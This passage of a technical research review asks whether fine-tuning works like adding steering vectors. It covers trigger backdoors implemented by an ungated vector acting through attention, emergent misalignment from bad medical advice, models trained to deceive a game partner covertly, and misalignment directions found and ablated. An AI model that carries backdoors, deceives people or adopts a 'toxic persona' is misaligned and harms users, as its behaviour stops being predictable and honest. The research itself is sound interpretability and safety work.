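An adapter after the block also can't reproduce every change to the MLP's weights. It receives only the sum of the MLP's output and the stream that bypassed the MLP, and often can't separate them. In one of the paper's examples, a layer computes x + ReLU(x). Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can rescale ReLU(x) but not x, while a linear adapter after the block can rescale only the sum. Training the weights and the adapter together beat either method alone by up to 3.8%, so weight changes and added shifts are not fully interchangeable.

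On six reasoning benchmarks, rank-8 linear adapters after every block came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with about 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Some gaps on individual benchmarks were larger, such as 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a benchmark of long nested list operations. LoRA also did better than the adapters on Qwen3-4B, averaging 0.8 points above full fine-tuning.

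Rank-8 adapters are not constant vectors, but the paper also tested one constant vector per layer and a rank-1 adapter per layer. The three methods correspond fairly well to the three versions of the hypothesis:

| Model | Constant vector | Rank-1 adapter (gated offset) | Rank-8 adapter (direction can vary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
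| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

The numbers are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. A gate helped clearly on Gemma, somewhat on Qwen and not at all on Llama. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the constant vector was 1.7 points behind full fine-tuning and the rank-1 adapter was 0.9 points behind. Constant vectors came fairly close to full fine-tuning, but on the three smaller models additional directions closed most of the remaining gap. Gröger and colleagues, using other tasks and a different training setup, found that constant vectors performed no worse than LoRA.

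An adapter can match the accuracy of fine-tuning without reproducing what fine-tuning did inside the model. Adila and Cooper computed the exact shifts between original and fine-tuned hidden states and found that they lay close to a small number of directions, as the hypothesis suggests. But when they replaced the exact shifts with the best linear function of the hidden state, the match to the fine-tuned model's output became no better than that of ReFT, an existing steering method. Fine-tuning may therefore shift hidden states along few directions, but by amounts that no linear gate captures.

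### When a constant is good enough

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give conditions under which a constant vector can stand in for an adapter. Let s be a dial that turns the adapter from off (0) to fully on (1). For small s, the hidden state at a given layer is approximately

h(x) + s d(x)

where d(x) is the rate at which the hidden state changes as the dial starts to turn. This vector depends on the input x. Kunda and colleagues remove the dependence by averaging d(x) over a data set, which gives the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error. For a single matrix, the average is just ΔWμ, the shared part in Gröger and colleagues' split. For a deeper layer it also includes the response of the layers in between.

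The error has two sources. The first is curvature, meaning that the hidden state may not move in a straight line as s grows, and the bound on this error increases with s². The second is variation between inputs, for which Kunda and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2. L is the largest distance between any two hidden states in the data, and Q is the fastest rate at which d changes as the hidden state changes. On a narrow data set L is small, so a constant vector must be fairly accurate unless Q is large. The guarantee weakens as the inputs become more varied, so a constant vector that describes an adapter well on its training topic may describe it badly on unrelated prompts, which are the ones that matter for emergent misalignment.

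### How a constant vector can have an input-dependent effect

Suppose now that fine-tuning really has produced a constant offset v, and that it enters the residual stream just before an attention module. Leaving aside normalization, every query grows by W_Q v and every key by W_K v, where W_Q is the query matrix. The score between tokens i and j, which ordinary attention divides by √d, where d is the length of the query vector, then changes by

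[q_i·(W_K v) + (W_Q v)·k_j + (W_Q v)·(W_K v)] / √d

The term q_i·(W_K v) depends on the query, so the change in score differs from input to input. But this term is the same for every j, as is the last term. Adding the same amount to all of token i's scores does not change the softmax output, so both terms cancel. The middle term remains because it depends on the key k_j, and it shifts attention toward tokens whose keys point along W_Q v.

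This changes slightly in the models that Gröger and colleagues studied, because those models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The query term then differs between near and distant tokens and no longer cancels, so both the query and the keys affect how attention shifts.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each receives half of the attention. If v raises the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. In another prompt, the same v might raise both scores by 2, which would leave the weights unchanged.

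The effect on the values is simpler, because v just adds W_V v to each one. Since the attention weights sum to one, this part of v's effect on the attention output is another constant offset, W_O W_V v. The offset v then reaches the MLP, where the first-order formula applies with Δh = v. Each unit multiplies its share of v by input-dependent factors such as φ(W_g h), so v has almost no effect through a unit whose gate is shut.

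A single ReLU unit can turn a constant offset into a trigger. Suppose the unit's input is −3 on ordinary prompts and −1 on prompts with a certain cue, so it outputs zero on both. An offset that adds 2 everywhere changes these inputs to −1 and 1, and the unit now activates only on prompts with the cue. The fine-tuned part contains no gate, and the network could already distinguish the two kinds of prompt before fine-tuning. This may be how Wang and colleagues got cue-dependent behavior from an ungated vector.

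A behavior that appears only on some inputs is therefore not evidence that the learned parameters contain a gate. Measurements inside the model have the same problem. If fine-tuning adds an offset at layer 10, the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states at layer 30 reflects how the layers in between transformed that offset. This difference can change direction from prompt to prompt even if the offset at layer 10 is constant.

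Gröger and colleagues proved that no change to a block's attention parameters can add exactly the same nonzero vector to the block's output on every input. Even if the change makes attention add a constant vector, the MLP in the same block responds to that vector differently on different inputs. The proof covers all nonzero hidden states, including enormous ones that no prompt would produce, so such a change could still produce a nearly constant shift on real text.

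### The best direction depends on the context

If later layers respond so differently to the same vector, can one direction promote the same concept everywhere? Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust. They measured a concept by the total probability that the model gives to words associated with it. To first order, the effect of adding v on that probability is a product of three factors:

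- capacity: how much v changes the model's output at all;
- responsiveness: how much room the context leaves for the concept's probability to move;
- alignment: how well the change in output favors the concept's words over others.

For each concept, Shafran and Geva took eight neutral contexts and calculated the direction with the best alignment in each. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. They became more similar in later layers, but for most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When a direction was used in a different context, it achieved less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

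This counts against the idea that a concept has one direction that works equally well in every context. It is weaker evidence against the claim that fine-tuning adds one vector, because that vector doesn't have to be the best one in any context. Suppose each context's best direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that context, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. If the best directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each other, the shared direction has a cosine similarity of √0.2, or about 0.45, with each of them. Fine-tuning could add an offset along the shared direction and compensate for the imperfect match by making the offset larger or adding offsets at many layers.

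Fixed directions did steer the models in Shafran and Geva's own tests. Restricting a learned direction to the part of the hidden state that most affects the output improved its steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The alignment results are also based on small changes and the probabilities of particular words, while fine-tuning may make larger changes and affect a whole answer.

The results do limit how uniform the effect of a constant offset can be. When Shafran and Geva added steering vectors weakly enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of words that were already most likely. An offset toward reckless advice should therefore have more effect where a reckless answer was already plausible. Low responsiveness cut the effect on a concept by 95%, and low capacity cut it by 84%. Where alignment was low, the vector could even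 suppress the concept it was meant to promote. A fine-tuned model may therefore show less of the trained behavior than the original on some prompts, even if its offset has the same sign and strength on all of them.

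## Models trained on risky choices and hidden functions

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning learns a constant offset in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They chose tasks in which a model draws a conclusion that none of its training examples contains. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the evidence for the conclusion is in the training data, not in the prompt, or context.

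### Four tasks

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) give an example of such reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from known cities to a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single example revealed the answer. When asked afterwards which city the code stood for, the model named it correctly 56% of the time. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning essentially failed. The model had apparently worked out the city during training rather than while answering.

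Wang and colleagues reused this task and a similar one with disguised functions. They added two tasks about risk that Betley and colleagues had designed to test whether models can describe their own learned behavior.

| Task | What the model trains on | What counts as generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choosing the risky option every time, or the safe one every time | Describing itself as risk-seeking or cautious |
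| Risk backdoor | Choosing the risky option if a trigger is present, and the safe one otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor |
| Disguised city | Distances and compass directions between a codenamed city and others | Naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Disguised function | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed Python function | Describing the function in words and in code |

In a typical risk question, one internet meme is certain to get 100 likes and another will get either 1,000 or none. The training data never labels either option as risky. Each task has a validation set of new questions of the same kind as in training. Each also has a test set, which uses the different kind of question in the right-hand column and is the only set that measures out-of-context reasoning.

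### What the adapters added

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either at every layer or on the output matrix of a single layer. For the risk questions, a single adapter between layers 20 and 30 did as well as adapters at every layer, and layer 22 was best. For the function 3x + 2 and the city Tokyo, adapters at every layer failed the test almost completely. A single adapter at layer 2 did much better on the function, and one at layer 15 had some success with Tokyo.

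The researchers suspect that the larger set of adapters overfits the training data. If so, a model can learn from the same examples in at least two ways, only one of which generalizes. Their cosine measurements come from single-layer adapters at the layer that worked best for each task, so the measurements apply to the kind of learning that generalizes.

A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions. To see how many each adapter used, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson before the battle of Trafalgar. They skipped the earliest tokens because the added vectors sometimes became unusually large there. Almost all of the 780 pairs formed by these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter wrote along nearly the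 same line on both texts. The published comparison covers every task except the backdoor.

In preliminary experiments with a smaller adapter trained on safe choices, the researchers kept the signs of the similarities instead of taking absolute values. The similarities were still close to 1 on about 90 tokens of unrelated text, apart from the first token, so the adapter pushed in nearly the same direction on the rest, though possibly by different amounts. This alone doesn't show that training produced the shared direction, because the random adapters described earlier also pushed different inputs in largely the same direction.

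### Replacing the adapter with a vector

A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector and see whether the behavior survives. Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector in two ways. They either scaled the 20 vectors from the training example to equal length and averaged them, or took the first principal component of those 20 vectors, the direction along which they vary most. In both cases they set the vector's strength to the adapter's average push in that direction and added it unconditionally.

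On the function task, these extracted vectors matched the adapter in the early layers, but their results varied more between runs and they generalized less well. This could be because the adapter had a gate that mattered, because the small part of its output outside the main direction mattered, or because 20 tokens were too few for a good estimate.

Some of the extracted vectors have a recognizable meaning. The researchers compared each vector with the vectors the model uses to choose its output words. For the safe-choice vector at layer 22, the closest matches included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for "reduce", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The closest matches for the Tokyo vector were meaningless fragments.

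Wang and colleagues also trained vectors from scratch, without an adapter. These vectors did as well as LoRA or better on the three tasks without a backdoor. The researchers added the vector only at the last token before the answer for the risk questions, and only at the codename's tokens for the cities and functions tasks. Adding it only at the codename is equivalent to a gate set by hand to 1 on the codename and 0 elsewhere, so the trained vectors' success on the cities and functions tasks supports a gated offset at least as much as a constant one.

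The tasks were also easier to solve with a single vector than the original ones. Wang and colleagues studied one city or function at a time, whereas Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on five cities or 19 functions. One vector added everywhere could push a model toward Tokyo, but it could hardly also make the model associate a different codename with Paris. The natural solution for multiple cities or functions is several offsets, each with a gate that opens for its own codename, which a higher-rank adapter can provide.

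Even the constant vectors, which are the same for every token when they are added to the MLP's output, contribute different amounts to the residual stream. In Gemma 3, a normalization step rescales the MLP's output to a standard size before it enters the residual stream, so the same added vector makes up a larger share of the result on tokens where the MLP's original output is small.

### Different training runs find different vectors

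If a codename stands for London, a natural candidate for the steering vector is the average hidden state for "London" minus the hidden state for the codename. This vector works well for steering in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in their random seed, also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

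One explanation is that later layers ignore many directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this in terms of the matrix J that gives the first-order effect of a change in the hidden state on the output. If J*u* = 0, then

J(*v* + *u*) = J*v*

so *v* and *v* + *u* have the same first-order effect, however large *u* is. Wang and colleagues started each vector at a random point and used no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights). Components that don't affect the training loss could therefore survive from the random start, and random starts in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

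Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, such as politeness. For each trait, they extracted two vectors by different methods. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that barely affect the text would also have similar effects.

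A study of refusal gives firmer support. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors from three methods and traced which connections between a model's components carried each vector's effect. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of another.

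Learned directions can be much more predictable than in Wang and colleagues' runs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes student models fine-tuned on number sequences from a teacher model whose system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) gave it some trait. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's hidden states shifted increasingly along the teacher's vector for that trait. When the teacher was neutral, the shift's alignment with that vector stayed at about 0.1.

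The variation between runs is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that each fine-tuned model have one direction. But because of this variation, two models can have learned the same behavior even if their vectors look unrelated, and a vector from one model may be useless for removing the behavior from another.

### A backdoor without a gate

Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector to do the backdoor task, in which the model has to choose the risky option when the system prompt contains the trigger and the safe option when it doesn't. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, and validation accuracy was close to 1.0, about the same as with LoRA. This is surprising because the vector is the same with or without the trigger.

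They suggest that the vector works through attention. As derived earlier, a constant vector shifts attention toward tokens whose keys match it. If the trigger's value vectors happen to point toward risk, training only has to produce a vector that makes the last token's queries match the trigger's keys. The last token then attends to the trigger and picks up the push toward risk only when the trigger is present.

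Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has 100 tokens with equal attention scores, so each receives 1% of the attention. If the vector raises only the trigger's score, by 6, the trigger's share becomes e⁶/(e⁶ + 99), or about 80%. In a prompt without the trigger, every token keeps its 1%. The same vector can also push the model directly toward safe answers, so it would answer safely unless the trigger's effect outweighs that push.

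Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by running the model with the vector but replacing the last token's queries with the original model's from a chosen layer onward. When they replaced the queries at all layers, the trigger stopped working, so the backdoor depends on how the vector changes those queries. The test does not show that attention moves to the trigger in particular, or that the trigger's values point toward risk, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

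Steering vectors don't usually work by changing attention weights. Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to three models while holding all attention weights fixed, and the vector lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. Holding the value vectors fixed instead removed 64% of the effect. Their refusal vector was the average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, and it had to produce refusal or compliance regardless of the prompt. A vector that must act differently on different prompts could benefit more from changing attention weights, because those weights already depend on what the prompt contains.

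The result shows that a trigger does not require a learned gate, but leaves open whether LoRA learns one when it can. The adapter in this task also reached nearly perfect validation accuracy, but without the cosine measurement it is unclear whether the adapter used a constant offset, a gated one or several directions. The result may depend on the training data. In preliminary experiments, validation accuracy was much worse when the researchers trained the model to behave normally, rather than cautiously, in the absence of the trigger.

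Both the vector and LoRA failed on the test set. The trained models did worse than the original model when asked whether they had a backdoor. The task is therefore not an example of out-of-context reasoning in Gemma 3 12B, so it cannot show whether such reasoning ever needs more than a vector.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in *From Poisoned to Aware*, where they put backdoors in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and asked them to name their triggers. Both models scored 0 out of 1. Training on reversed examples, with the response before the prompt, raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' size, and size may also be the problem with Gemma.

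In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) computed the average difference between a model's hidden states on its fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts. They then trained an extra adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. With the adapter, models reported the hidden behavior in all seven cases tested, although not on every prompt. The adapter did not recover the triggers, and the models often invented false ones, which suggests that a direction can encode a behavior without the condition that triggers it.

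### Models that describe their own behavior

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to take risks describe themselves as risk-seeking, an ability they call behavioral self-awareness. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) then asked how small a change could produce it. They used Gemma 2 9B for risky choices, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B for insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B for a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without revealing that aim.

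The scores are the share of answers that describe the learned behavior correctly:

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from adapter outputs | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

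A trained vector did at least as well as the rank-1 adapter every time, so the adapter's ability to vary its strength gave it no visible advantage. The larger adapters scored 6 or 7 points higher than the trained vector on the word game, which may need more than one direction. Bozoukov and colleagues report the best single layer for each task, which makes the rank-1 adapter look somewhat better than it is.

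The extracted vector should be an even cleaner test. A rank-1 adapter writes only along its vector *b*, so the main direction of its outputs should be *b*, and replacing the adapter with that direction would remove only the gate. But the reported similarities don't fit this. The *b* of an adapter trained on risk has a similarity of 0.02 with the *b* of one trained on insecure code, but −0.27 with the direction extracted from the insecure-code adapter. The two similarities should have the same magnitude. The extraction may have used a different adapter or picked up something besides the adapter's own output, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.76 on insecure code is hard to attribute to the gate.

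"Self-awareness" may overstate what the vectors do. In one of the questions, the model must say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that makes everything related to risk more prominent would produce the answer "risk" even if the model had no access to facts about itself. Preliminary experiments by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. When they reworded such questions to remove the word "you", the vector affected the answers about as much as before, at roughly the same layers.

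This reading also explains why the vectors don't transfer between subjects. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied risk vectors to questions about insecure code, the vectors scored between 0.18 and 0.22. Code vectors scored about 0.11 on questions about risk. A general capacity for self-description should have transferred better. The near-zero similarities between the two sets of vectors are weaker evidence, because vectors also differ a lot between runs on a single task.

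Self-reports can also track broader changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models with emergent misalignment rate themselves as more harmful than the original model rates itself. Their ratings fall again after further training reverses the misalignment. An offset toward harmfulness would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not look for one inside the model.

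### Constant or gated?

For risky choices, the evidence favors a constant offset. One direction dominates the adapter's output even on unrelated text, and a vector with no gate reproduces both the choices and the self-descriptions. This is expected, since the training data contains only choices between risk and safety, all answered the same way.

For cities and functions, the results support a single direction but don't distinguish well between a constant offset and a gated one, because they don't include the length of the adapter's output vector. If the Tokyo adapter's output is ten times as long on the codename as on the Trafalgar passage, its offset is gated, even though every cosine similarity is 1.

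A constant offset should also change the model's behavior on subjects unrelated to risk, wherever the later layers respond to the offset's direction, because the adapter trained on gambles writes in its usual direction even during a passage about Nelson. Neither study tested this. The test questions in both studies concern the trained behavior, and a gated offset would be active on those questions too.

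## Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice

Emergent misalignment allows a test that the experiments on risky choices did not, because its test questions are unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the vectors behind it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the 48-layer model described earlier. They trained the model on bad medical advice, a set of ordinary health questions answered with harmful recommendations. Emergent misalignment is easier to study with this data than with insecure code, because models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code.

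### The misalignment direction

Their main model had rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices of every layer, 336 adapters in total, and gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The researchers took aligned and misaligned answers and averaged the hidden states over all answer tokens, separately for each kind of answer and each layer. The misalignment direction at a layer is the difference between the two averages:

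*v* = (mean hidden state in misaligned answers) − (mean hidden state in aligned answers)

*v* compares two kinds of answer within the same model, so it captures how the model's state differs while it is giving a misaligned answer, including differences in topic and tone. It does not measure the change that fine-tuning made, Δh(x), which compares two models on the same text. Anything that fine-tuning adds equally to both kinds of answer cancels out, so a perfectly constant offset would not appear in *v* at the layer where it enters.

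Adding *v* to the original chat model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, made it misaligned. The researchers tried each layer in turn with a range of strengths. Steering caused misalignment from layer 12 to layer 31, and in the middle layers up to 50% of answers were misaligned, well above the rate in the fine-tuned model.

They then used directional ablation to remove the direction from a smaller model with rank-1 adapters on the MLP output matrices of nine layers. Before ablation, this model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer cut this to 0%, and removing the same direction everywhere cut it to 1%.

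Nine rank-1 adapters can write at most nine directions, so success with this model is weak evidence that fine-tuning prefers a single direction. A model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports provides better evidence. It had 336 rank-32 adapters, which left plenty of room to use other directions, and its training data wasn't about medicine. Removing one direction taken from the nine-adapter medical model still reduced the sports model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

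When the researchers computed *v* from answers about only one topic (gender, medicine or money), the resulting vectors steered the model toward narrower kinds of misbehavior. The gender vector, for example, made every misaligned answer sexist. These vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, so each may be the general direction plus a component for its topic.

### How far the direction transfers

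The transfer is less general than the sports result suggests. Nadaf points out that all the models in these experiments are low-rank fine-tunes of one released model, so the convergence is between updates to a common starting point.

The direction found in a model also depends on the format of its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), directions from models trained on advice and general chat were very similar to one another, but their similarity to directions from models trained on code was low and sometimes negative. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The medical model's misalignment rate was only 4.48% to begin with, which leaves little room to measure a reduction.

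Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the same pattern at a higher starting rate. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, and 21.4% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction over a band of layers cut this to 9.8%. Removing a random direction or one taken from an insecure-code model had almost no effect. Removing the model's own direction at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

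Two such directions can also have high cosine similarity simply because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, whatever the text is about. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction. The similarity between their financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest similarity between any two training topics was 0.27, for code and medicine, while directions from repeated runs on code alone had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. These results suggest that different kinds of bad advice share at most part of a direction.

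In the same paper, Drake and Eberstadt computed the average change in the hidden states of models trained on secure and on insecure code. In every instruction-tuned model, this change pointed back toward the model before instruction tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.80. This happened whether or not the code was secure, and it didn't by itself cause misalignment. The average change's similarity to the misalignment direction was at most 0.17, even in the rank-1 model, which had the highest misalignment rate. The largest shared component of Δh(x) may therefore have little to do with the behavior of interest.

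### Nine adapters as if-then rules

The nine-adapter model is a good test of the gate but a poor test of the single direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues interpret each *a* as an "if" filter and each *b* as a "then" vector. If the model had learned to give bad advice only about medicine, the filters should respond differently to medical and non-medical text.

The researchers sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were medical and whether they were aligned. To get medical answers to the standard questions, they added context such as "I am a doctor". They then trained classifiers to distinguish the groups using only the nine gate values. Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the best one, which separated misaligned from aligned medical answers, reached only 69%.

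These figures imply that the gates are weak, since a gate that opened for medicine and closed for everything else would separate the topics almost perfectly. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 69% means that their centers are about one standard deviation apart, and 60% means about half a standard deviation. Some of the weakness may be noise, because many tokens in a medical answer aren't medical.

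To reduce the noise, the researchers retrained the classifiers on the tokens that contributed most to the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model. Only two adapters then had much weight in separating misaligned medical answers from misaligned answers on other topics. Six others had substantial weight in separating misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. The researchers concluded that two of the nine adapters specialize in medical misalignment and six in general misalignment. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division, so the division applies to the vectors the adapters write as well as to the text that activates them.

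Bad medical advice therefore taught this model both a narrow behavior and a broad one. A single gated offset for the whole model can't describe both. Two offsets would come closer, one with medical content and a partly selective gate, and one with general content and a gate that is open on nearly all inputs.

All these gate values come from answers, though, so a higher gate during misaligned answers could be a cause or a consequence of the misalignment.

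### Why the adapter's vector doesn't match the direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter, at layer 24. Its vector *b* and the measured direction *v* at the same layer both cause misalignment, yet their cosine similarity is 0.04. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.014, positive or negative, so *b* and *v* are only slightly more similar than random vectors.

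The way *v* is computed may explain part of this. Within one model, the adapter contributes to *v* only through the difference between its average gate on misaligned answers and its average gate on aligned ones. If the two averages are nearly equal, *b* almost cancels out. A nearly constant offset should therefore produce a low similarity, so a low similarity is not evidence that *b* is irrelevant.

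To see what the small overlap does, the researchers removed *v* from *b*, which cut misaligned answers from 17% to 13%, according to Nadaf. This edit shortens *b* by less than a tenth of a percent, so unless the drop is sampling noise, a tiny part of *b* causes a substantial share of the misalignment. Removing *v* from the whole hidden state at layer 24 cut misalignment much further, by 76%, and removing it at all layers cut it by 98%.

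The model has no other adapter, so everything at layer 24 except the adapter's contribution is what the original model would compute on the same text. Given the gap between those two results, most of the component that matters along *v* must come from the original model. The adapter apparently relies on a distinction that the network already makes, and ablation removes that distinction along with the adapter's small share of it.

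The effects of the two vectors become more similar in later layers. When the researchers steered the original model with *b* and *v* separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42, far higher than with random vectors. Different vectors can evidently have similar effects once later layers have processed them, as different refusal vectors did in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

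Nadaf describes *v* as a direction the model reads and *b* as one the adapter writes, and tested this distinction in training. Removing a small persona subspace from the hidden states during fine-tuning eliminated broad misalignment, as reported earlier, but removing it from the weight gradient, so that the weights couldn't change along it, did not. The adapter can apparently still write to a direction when one way of doing so is blocked.

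### Vectors taken from the fine-tuned change

If fine-tuning adds an offset, the average change it makes to the hidden states should work as a steering vector. Researchers tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by training single-layer adapters on insecure code. Adapters at layers 21 and 41 caused clear misalignment, one at layer 31 caused somewhat less, and one at layer 51 caused essentially none. For each rank-32 adapter, they then averaged the changes it made on unrelated text, using only the changes that agreed best with the others.

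Adding these averages to the original model produced misaligned answers, with the same chauvinism and enthusiasm for crime. But the vectors had to be scaled to 20 to 150 times their measured size, and at equal levels of misalignment the steered model was less coherent than the fine-tuned one. This is evidence against a constant offset at one layer. An offset that is weak on unrelated text and much stronger on the test questions would explain why the vectors had to be scaled up, but would not by itself explain the loss of coherence.

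Spreading the vectors across layers seems to work better. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting change at each layer over 6,000 coding requests to get one vector per layer. Adding these vectors to the original model at three times their measured strength made it comply with more harmful requests than the fine-tuned model did, and its answers contained less stray code. Vectors from medical, financial and sports advice also raised compliance.

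But those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, while emergent misalignment mainly shows in harmful answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong signal on one of the two benchmarks, StrongREJECT, in models that were clearly misaligned on the usual questions. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work reporting that even random vectors can weaken a model's refusals. Their result is therefore better evidence that the average change weakens refusals than that it produces a general disposition to do harm.

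Zhang and colleagues compared hidden states, so their result doesn't depend on how the output is judged. They took the average change that fine-tuning made to the hidden states on the training prompts, added it to the original model's hidden states on unrelated prompts, and checked whether the result was closer to the fine-tuned model's. It generally was at layer 32 of 64, but there were exceptions at the last layer. So part of the change is common to the training prompts and the unrelated ones, as a weakly gated offset requires.

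### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to investigate what the direction represents. This network rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which people can interpret by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, using text similar to the model's pre-training data.

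Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in health, law, car maintenance and other fields, then looked for features that had become more active on 44 test questions. From the 1,000 largest increases, they selected the ten features that most strongly control misalignment. Adding any of these to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The most effective one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active in pre-training texts that quote morally questionable characters and in prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, especially sarcastic bad advice.

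The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated all the paper's misaligned models from all the aligned ones. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers didn't appear until the share was between 25% and 75%. This is consistent with an offset that grows steadily but affects the output only past some threshold.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the broad spread to the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate in pre-training. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the training loss. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model does too. Some evidence for this comes from reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

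But different training sets activate different combinations of the ten features and produce different kinds of misbehavior, so the features don't reduce to one persona. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors.

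*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature associated with "evil" personas raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never had such an effect. But how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how well it worked for steering. In two of the models, the features that were best at causing misalignment didn't consistently remove it after fine-tuning had produced it, so a direction that can cause a behavior is not necessarily the one that fine-tuning used.

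*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior across a set of fine-tuned models and found that most of the variation lay along one shared dimension. Several internal directions could produce that pattern if fine-tuning strengthened them together, so there may be more variety inside the model than in its behavior.

### Does a small adapter force the broad solution?

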